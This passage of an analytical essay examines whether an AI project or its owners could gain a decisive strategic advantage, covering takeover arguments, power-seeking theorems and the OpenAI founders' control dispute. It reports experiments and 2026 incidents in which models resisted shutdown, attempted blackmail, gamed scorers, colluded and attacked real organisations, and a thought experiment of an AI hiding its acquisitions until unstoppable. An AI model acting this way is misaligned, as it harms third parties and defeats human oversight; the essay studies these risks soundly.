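$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^2, \qquad I(t) = \frac{1}{k\,(T - t)}$$

where *k* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, as Bostrom says of a similar equation of his own. But take a follower on the same curve, four months behind. When the leader is one month from *T*, it is 5 times as capable as the follower. When it is a quarter of a month away, it is 17 times as capable. This is why Bostrom thinks a project that starts just behind could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

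All these figures are ratios of measured ability, and whether they can be turned into ratios of power is disputed. Even "twice as capable" has no single meaning. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 6* observed that a more powerful computer may calculate twice as many square roots in the same time but forecast the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead. A factor of 16 on some test could likewise mean sixteen times as much useful work or only a small gain, such as a few more days' warning of a storm.

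In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used productivity instead, estimating that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If doubling ability doubles productivity, that takes about 13.3 doublings. A project with a four-month lead would be that far ahead only if its ability doubled about every nine days. If its ability doubled every four months, it would need a lead of nearly four and a half years. A company with $100 billion to spend would need to become only 100 times as productive, but its ability would still have to double about every 18 days with a four-month lead, or it would need a lead of more than two years with a four-month doubling time.

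Christiano thought a jump of this size was conceivable but unlikely. He argued that technologies usually spread because inventors gain more by selling them than by keeping them. He also argued that a small group with a secret method will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the method is extraordinarily good.

One reader replied that a project might not need to outproduce the world if it could surpass the world's armies or steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to rob everyone else. But he accepted that his calculation could fail if there were a sudden change in which resources matter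 most. If AI research quickly became the world's most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

### Decisive leads in the past

The readers of *Superintelligence 7* looked for historical examples of a small group with a decisive advantage. One suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others objected that the conquests owed much to European diseases and to the many local enemies of both empires who joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could also have human allies. It might advise one side on strategy in a war between human factions and end up in charge when the war was over.

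Kokotajlo is right that a conqueror doesn't need to bring a whole army. But the Spanish weren't more intelligent than the people they defeated. They had steel, horses and immunity to smallpox. Their success is evidence that unfamiliar advantages can be decisive, but we can't infer much from it about whether intelligence alone could provide them.

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, while the Soviets couldn't retaliate. Alexander thinks true superintelligence would be the same kind of decisive strategic advantage, but its holder might be able to use it without bloodshed.

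The American lead may not have been decisive, and the United States didn't try to use it to take control of the world. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group with the same bombs could hardly have taken control.

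In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition defeated a large army very quickly, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A state that wanted to dominate today's world would have to disarm several countries that have them, or persuade those countries not to fire.

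Rivals can also act before the lead becomes decisive. Alexander suggests that if China expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months ahead of it, its options would include giving in or attacking American data centres. A lead that rivals believe to be decisive can therefore provoke opposition that an unnoticed lead would not.

### Whether one project can pull away

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a shared blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Both agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one system outgrows the rest of the world, while Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy.

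Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It sells almost nothing and improves them in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones from its inventor.

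He then argued that the winner of a competition wins by more when resources are unequal or when a design depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers narrow the gap. Yudkowsky agreed with all of these factors but added another, which was how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

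Hanson and Yudkowsky also read history differently. Hanson counted three great accelerations in growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming, by his estimate, spread about equally through farmers expanding and neighbours copying them. The first industrial regions gained even less over others, because they needed the rest of the economy and could be imitated. He attributed this shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky thought the next transition might be more like the first. AI projects of the time mostly wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another, and he compared them to separate species that don't exchange genes.

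This stemmed from a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the mind's basic design. He noted that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, but they have no part in the economy and don't surpass us in any branch of science by knowing more. He guessed that building a mind might take about ten more major insights. Hanson emphasised content, the mind's huge stock of knowledge and skills. He compared a mind to a city. New York is great because of its people and businesses, and a better street plan in the desert wouldn't attract many of them. He argued that if a group of humans were given slightly better brains and left alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them.

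Modern AI gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A fairly simple design learned a wide range of skills when it was scaled up, as Yudkowsky's view suggests. But it learned them from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's claim that machines would somehow have to inherit what was in our heads. Rival companies' AI systems also have very similar designs, so they are less like separate species than Yudkowsky expected. But people still do much of the research, and both men were describing a time when they no longer would, so the crucial test of the local takeoff hasn't happened.

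Hanson has kept to his view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that innovation consists mostly of many small advances and an occasional larger one, and that citations to academic papers show the same pattern in every field. He predicts from past accelerations that the next transition will take roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that there is a trend but asks what rule of inference allows him to extend it. The question is reasonable, because three past transitions in which no machine was designing its successor are weak evidence about one in which machines might. But Hanson never claimed certainty, and in 2011 he said that there was a small chance of a local takeoff and that it was worth protecting against.

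Brundage also reports a doubt about the first step of the feedback loop. Grace looked for evidence that more funding makes a technology improve faster and found surprisingly little. Funding is only a rough measure of research effort, but if extra human effort often brings little extra progress, the same could be true of extra effort by machines.

### Whether the intelligence would bring power

A project could pull far ahead in ability and still be unable to dominate anyone. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, makes this objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He accuses Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the fairly small increase in brain size that made humans dominant, but Davis replies that the much larger increase over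 the whole earlier history of animals had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis suggests that the better comparison might be an elephant and a mouse, where the more intelligent animal does not dominate the other.

In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, replies that Bostrom never claimed an AI would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the obvious limits of human power, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over us. MIRI also argues that the elephant comparison is too modest, because machines could differ from us far more than one mammal differs from another, at least in speed.

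Davis discounts speed because it only saves time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one does by taking ten times as long. MIRI responds that saving time is the danger, since an AI that thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis is right about what the slower machine could eventually do, but MIRI seems to have the stronger argument, because in a conflict the slower side wouldn't have time to finish.

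However, MIRI concedes in a note to the same reply that thinking may not be the slowest part of research. If a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, the AI has to wait for someone to build it. Suppose a human team needs ten years to develop a technology, eight for thinking and two for experiments and construction. An AI that thinks ten times faster finishes in 2.8 years. One that thinks a million times faster does its thinking in about four minutes but still needs two years for the experiments and construction, so overall it is only five times as fast as the humans.

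An AI could shorten the two years by choosing its experiments better, running many at once, or replacing some with simulations. How much this would help must vary widely between fields. A software experiment can take seconds, but a factory needs metal, power and permits, and nobody can make patients in a drug trial age faster. Even so, getting a new weapon in two years when rivals need ten could be a very large military advantage. Physical bottlenecks make the explosive versions of Bostrom's story less likely, but a slower version is still possible, in which rivals and governments have more time to react.

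Prediction is also limited because small errors in measuring the starting conditions of a chaotic system grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by about 20 days, and making them a million times more precise extends it by about 40. This limit would apply to a superintelligence too, and a plan that depends on predicting a whole society for years ahead may be impossible for anyone to make. But chaos would hinder an AI that adapted every day much less than one that followed a single elaborate plan, because an agent that can observe and correct quickly can often manage without long forecasts. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without predicting the weather.

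Intelligence may become harder to increase. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI research could one day stall because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. The result might be computers as smart as people but with faster access to knowledge. Individual humans might have the same access by then, which would reduce the machines' advantage.

The distinction between intelligence and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that humans owe their power mostly to technology, because our control over the world has grown enormously since prehistoric times while our biological intelligence has hardly changed. AI tools also make people more powerful, so they think it's misleading to compare a superintelligent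 machine with an unaided human brain. They also doubt that AI can greatly surpass people at some of the most important tasks, and predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Even if they are right about the source of human power, Bostrom's story could still happen, because an AI would start with human technology, as in the *Superintelligence FAQ*'s reply about the lions. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* similarly argued that if culture made humans powerful by letting them store and pass on knowledge, anything much better at this might become very powerful too. Machines can make exact copies of what they have learned, which people can't. But the emphasis on technology does undermine the comparison with lions and chimpanzees, since those animals never had human tools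 to defend themselves with. The predictions about forecasting and persuasion can be tested, and both would have to be wrong by a wide margin for an AI to have the strategy and manipulation superpowers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through society, takes time. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work to use it. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, they expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further. Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that a better model will quickly run the economy.

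Slow diffusion is less certain to protect the world from a single leader. A project like UberTool could privately use its AI to improve the AI, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. If everyone else is slow to adopt AI, the first organisation to use it fully may gain a larger lead. But a project that wants power over the physical world eventually has to get its technology into factories, armies and supply chains, where it faces the same delays.

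### Recent leads

The gap between published models gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts now. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models overall. That is near the short end of the leads Bostrom found in earlier technologies, and it fits Hanson's expectation that information leaks. But the comparison leaves out unreleased systems, and a company's best internal system may be well ahead of anything it has released. A project that planned to follow Bostrom's path would have a strong reason to keep its best system unreleased.

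The speed of improvement matters as much as the gap. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasts towards shorter timelines. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder was as likely as not to exist by late 2029, and he moved that date earlier. The group estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. With a four-month doubling time, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of about 1.7. To reach Christiano's 10,000, a project would need a much longer lead or a much shorter doubling time. An automated coder might shorten the doubling time if writing code is what holds AI research back, but it would help much less if the main constraint is the computing power needed for experiments.

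## When the machine itself holds the power

A project that gained a decisive strategic advantage would probably owe it mostly to its AI. If the AI's goals differed from its owners' goals, the AI might hold the power instead of them. People who worry about this usually imagine a machine that is extremely good at pursuing goals people don't share, and rarely one that hates anyone. The usual argument is that a highly capable machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

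### Intelligence without good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the first of these claims the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other.) His examples of possible final goals include calculating the digits of pi forever and counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island.

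Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This lets him avoid the common objection that a really intelligent machine would notice how pointless such a goal is. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain like anyone else, except for pain on a future Tuesday. On a Sunday, he would rather have agony on Tuesday than a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom adds that even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to understand them.

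Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It rules out the idea that enough intelligence guarantees decency, but it doesn't predict which goals a particular way of building machines will produce, so it can't show that a superintelligence would probably have bad ones. Bostrom says we could predict a machine's behaviour if its designers managed to give it the goal they chose, or if it inherited its motives from a human template. By a template he meant a detailed copy of a human brain, but language models learn from human writing and may inherit some human motives too.

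### Counting sand

The other half of the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different agents will probably pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where a "drive" is a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word, because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans, not because they have a drive to file them. Similarly, a machine might protect itself because being destroyed would keep it from pursuing its other goals.

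Suppose a hotel on Boracay asks an extremely capable AI to count the sand on the island as accurately as possible, and this becomes the AI's only final goal. It begins harmlessly, with drones and a statistical model. But the AI can't improve the count if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because if the hotel loses interest in sand and reprograms it to handle bookings, the counting will stop. Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is in a sense even more basic than survival for software, which can make exact copies of itself. It may not matter which copy survives, as long as something keeps counting.

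The AI also has a reason to acquire resources. Better sensors and more computers would reduce the error, and the computers need electricity and money. The tide keeps moving the sand, so there is always some error left to reduce. People add to the error by carrying sand away on their towels, and they might see the electricity bill and shut the AI down. The more it takes, the more likely they are to object, so it has a reason to hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it. After that, without any anger toward people, it can clear the beaches and turn the island, and then much else, into counting equipment.

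This story depends on several assumptions. One is that the goal has no natural stopping point. An AI that only wanted an estimate to within 10% by Friday would have far less reason to go on, though it might still keep trying to become more certain that the estimate was right. Another is that the AI doesn't care about anything else enough to hold back. A third is that the AI is able to win. If people could easily defeat it, cooperating would produce a better count than rebelling, so good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

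Instrumental reasons don't always lead to conflict, either. Bostrom describes cases where an agent would choose to change its own final goals. If others can inspect its goals, it may make keeping its promises a final goal so that they trust it enough to make deals. The sand counter might do better as a trustworthy customer of the electricity company than as its enemy, at least while it still needed the company.

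### What the theorems prove

The story about sand is informal, and several researchers have tried to prove something more general. Turner and colleagues made the best-known attempt in the same paper that defines power as an average over goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives a simplified version of their theorems, then criticises how people use them.

The theorems use the same setting of states and rewards as that definition of power, with a finite number of states. They also assume that the agent plays perfectly, which Turner and colleagues call following an optimal policy. Suppose one action opens up a set of possible futures that contains a copy of everything a second action opens up, with the same structure but the states relabelled. Suppose also that the agent can't reach either set any other way. Then the first action is optimal for "most" reward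 functions, meaning that it is optimal at least as often as the second.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any assignment of rewards to states and counting across every possible shuffle of those rewards. For example, an agent can either switch itself off or go through a door and choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be arranged in 24 ways. Switching off is best only if it has the reward of 4, which happens in 6 of them. Going through the door is best in the other 18. With 99 rooms instead of three, the door would be best in 99% of the shuffles.

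In models of this kind, shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else. It therefore leaves an agent far fewer possible futures than staying on does, and optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that when an agent is patient, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents.

### From keeping options open to taking over

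David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doesn't dispute the mathematics but argues that it doesn't support the conclusion people want to draw from it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, power could be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

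The theorems are mainly about keeping options open, and an agent can do that without trying to dominate anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad also doubts that optimal policies tell us much about the systems people train. In the theorems, shutdown is a single state with a single reward value. A machine able to outwit humanity would presumably have a far richer picture of the world, and could consider the reasons for and against being shut down. Thorstad calls this the wise fool problem, because the argument requires an agent wise enough to defeat us but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. The reward that designers use in training is also distinct from whatever goals the system acquires.

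He uses his cleverest example to challenge the counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the example with three rooms, a Dreamland of 100 states would contain the best of all 103 final states in 97% of the shuffles, so most reward functions would now send the agent to Dreamland. If real agents would behave like this, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if real agents would treat the dream states as one because they are all much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict what agents do, including whether they avoid shutdown.

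Shuffling rewards also leaves out the people who choose them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these acts, some act other than helping would usually rank highest. Thorstad points out that this gives us no reason to expect even a moderately moral person to attack her.

I find it hard to see how the theorems could survive this as a forecast.

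The best replies rely on them much less. In a 2022 follow-up paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different training rewards would produce different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They predict that advanced training would then produce power-seeking systems for most reward settings. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond anything they have proved. Their argument also still counts reward settings, most of which no designer would choose.

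A more promising reply starts from an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also discusses. They divide the universe into regions and imagine an agent that adds up the value it sees in each. The agent strips a region of resources whenever it can gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there. Suppose it could lose at most 10 units of value by stripping the region where people live. If taking our resources would gain it only 5 units elsewhere, it has no reason to strip the region. If a later version can gain 1,000 units with the same resources, it takes them. The later version has the same goals and no drive to dominate anyone, but it is better at using our resources.

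Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and compares it to his grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. He adds that designers could give the human region a high value, in which case the agent would move resources towards us. They could also make the agent estimate how likely people are to find an act non-catastrophic, and give the act less weight if that probability is low. He is right that the model gives no reason to expect designers to choose a low value. But designers may fail to give a trained system the value they choose, and an agent that searches through enormous numbers of plans may well find one where its estimate of human opinion is wrong. The dispute then depends on how hard alignment is, which theorems about keeping options open can't settle.

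### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by dividing the argument for it into six premises. He estimated how likely each premise was to be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. The last premise concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

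| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

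Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate nearly all the AI agents that people use today. Someone who now considered the first two premises certain, and kept his other four numbers, would get 9.9%.

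Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can easily produce an estimate that is too low, because almost any event looks unlikely once someone splits it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Six steps at 90% each come to 53%, and six at 80% come to 26%, but few people can tell whether their confidence in such a premise is nearer to 80% or 90%.

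Estimating the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened is also hard. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of two steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step alone has a 50% chance, which suggests 25% for both. The right answer is 41%, because the first step, if it happens, is strong evidence that alignment is hard and raises the chance of the second to 82%. Carlsmith's method allows for this, but his estimate reflects it only if he raised his later numbers enough. A chain of premises can also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

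These criticisms don't show that the true figure is high. Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises much less than people suppose, and giving those premises lower probabilities would lower the overall figure. The list of premises is probably more useful than the figure, because two people with very different figures can use the list to find the premise they disagree about.

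### Experiments on shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether existing models resist being switched off. It gave models simple mathematics problems to solve. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100.

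The instructions conflicted, because they told the model both to complete the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. The behavior also looks like the sand counter's reasoning, since a model that is off can't finish its problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Confusion about the instructions explains that result much better than a settled aim of staying on.

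Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in fictional offices. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and may have seemed contrived to it. When the prompt asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. The experiment shows that models can choose harmful ways to avoid replacement, but we can't infer much from these percentages about how often they would do so at work.

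### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. To judge what these attacks show about AI and power, it helps to distinguish exceeding the scope of a task from seeking lasting power. An agent exceeds the scope of its task when it pursues the task by means its users didn't allow. It seeks lasting power when it tries to gain or keep control that would outlast the task. A courier who drives through red lights to deliver a parcel exceeds the scope of the job, while one who keeps the van does something closer to seeking lasting power.

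The larger incident began in July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol.

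The trouble started mostly with agents given impossible tasks, which the test's creators estimate make up 30% to 40% of the total. These agents looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. They soon worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

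METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The last figure is the best evidence here for instrumental convergence. Many agents gathered access because it might be useful, often without a clear idea how. By 13 July the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, though METR isn't sure what they used it for, if anything.

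Self-preservation was much less evident. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of completing their tasks, because the results would help the others. This is close to what Bostrom expected of software, where the survival of a particular copy may matter very little.

The incident also bears on Thorstad's point that existing systems can reproduce human moral judgements. Moral understanding had some effect on what the agents did, but far too little to make them safe. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because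 it regarded this as manipulation.

METR warns that its AI assistants made mistakes and that it didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. It also didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Its investigation stopped at 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its infrastructure after that.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. The testers had deliberately given the models open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions,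 in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it was trying to complete its task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible by permitted means. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

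In both incidents, agents clearly exceeded the scope of their tasks. In the OpenAI case they also gathered access they had no immediate use for, which is a limited kind of power-seeking. Neither report shows agents trying to gain lasting control over people, and the damage was far below the losses of more than a trillion dollars that Carlsmith used to illustrate his fourth premise.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents' tasks were short. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has little use for power after the test, so instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect it to keep any. A better test would use an agent with a goal that takes months or years, enough access to make a bid for control worthwhile, and no reason to think anyone is watching. Nobody could safely run that experiment with a highly capable system on the open internet, and weaker systems in closed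 environments may behave differently because they couldn't succeed.

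## When a few people hold the power through the machine

If an AI did exactly what its owners wanted, its own goals would not be a danger, but the owners could still use it to rule everyone else. Bostrom warned in 2003 that a superintelligence might serve only a select group. People at the leading AI companies have worried about this for about as long as those companies have existed, and they have mostly worried about each other.

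### The quarrel among OpenAI's founders

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015 with Sam Altman and several others. He was afraid of what Demis Hassabis might do with Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 he emailed his co-founder Greg Brockman that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Decoder (2024) quoted the email after a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made it public.

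By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for enough computing power, and Musk wanted to run it. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the negotiations. In one, Musk proposed to appoint four directors, with three more seats for his co-founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of 16, he would have a quarter of the votes.

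The same email undermines that assurance. Under Musk's rules, a new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven and preserved their majority for as long as he liked.

On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, saying that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though Musk said he didn't want it. OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. They thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Like Acton, they didn't rely on a person's present intentions to predict what he would do with more power.

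Musk had told them their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, saying that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that discussions were over.

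OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it and accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit, so the emails are not a neutral record. Another reply to Musk, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), added that he had surprised the others in 2017 by talking about his children controlling AGI when they discussed who would succeed him. Altman told the same story under oath in May 2026, recalling that Musk said "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. PBS reported Musk's argument that his majority stake and four of the seven seats would have counted for less as OpenAI took on more shareholders. His stake in Tesla had shrunk from a majority to about 15% in this way.

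The trial didn't settle who was right about control. Fortune (2026) explains that the judge and an advisory jury had to decide whether the founders' early exchanges had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Scripps News reports that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

Altman testified that the founders hadn't wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's board tried to check Altman's power as chief executive by firing him in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The staff's ability to leave gave them great power, though they used it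 to restore their leader. Their threat worked because OpenAI could build nothing without them, but a company whose AI did most of the research could let its staff quit.

### The power to refuse

No ruler can personally arrest every protester or collect every tax. Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, argues that rulers have always needed the support of soldiers, police and officials, and of taxpayers willing to pay for them. He quotes the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Ball thinks AI may end this dependence, because machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and governments could draw their revenue from data centres rather than from people's labour. Ball had joined OpenAI about six weeks earlier to lead a team on the future of free societies, and he notes that the views are his own.

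The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how much refusing orders can matter. Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power and sent tanks into the city. But the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed on its third day. The plotters commanded nearly every armed person in the country on paper, but they failed because they needed those people to fight for them.

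Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and in early June the army cleared the streets, killing hundreds of people or more. Many unpopular rulers have stayed in power for decades by keeping a small part of the population armed and well paid. Hume's remark is therefore a little too comforting, because the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs can be far below a majority, although until now it has never been close to zero.

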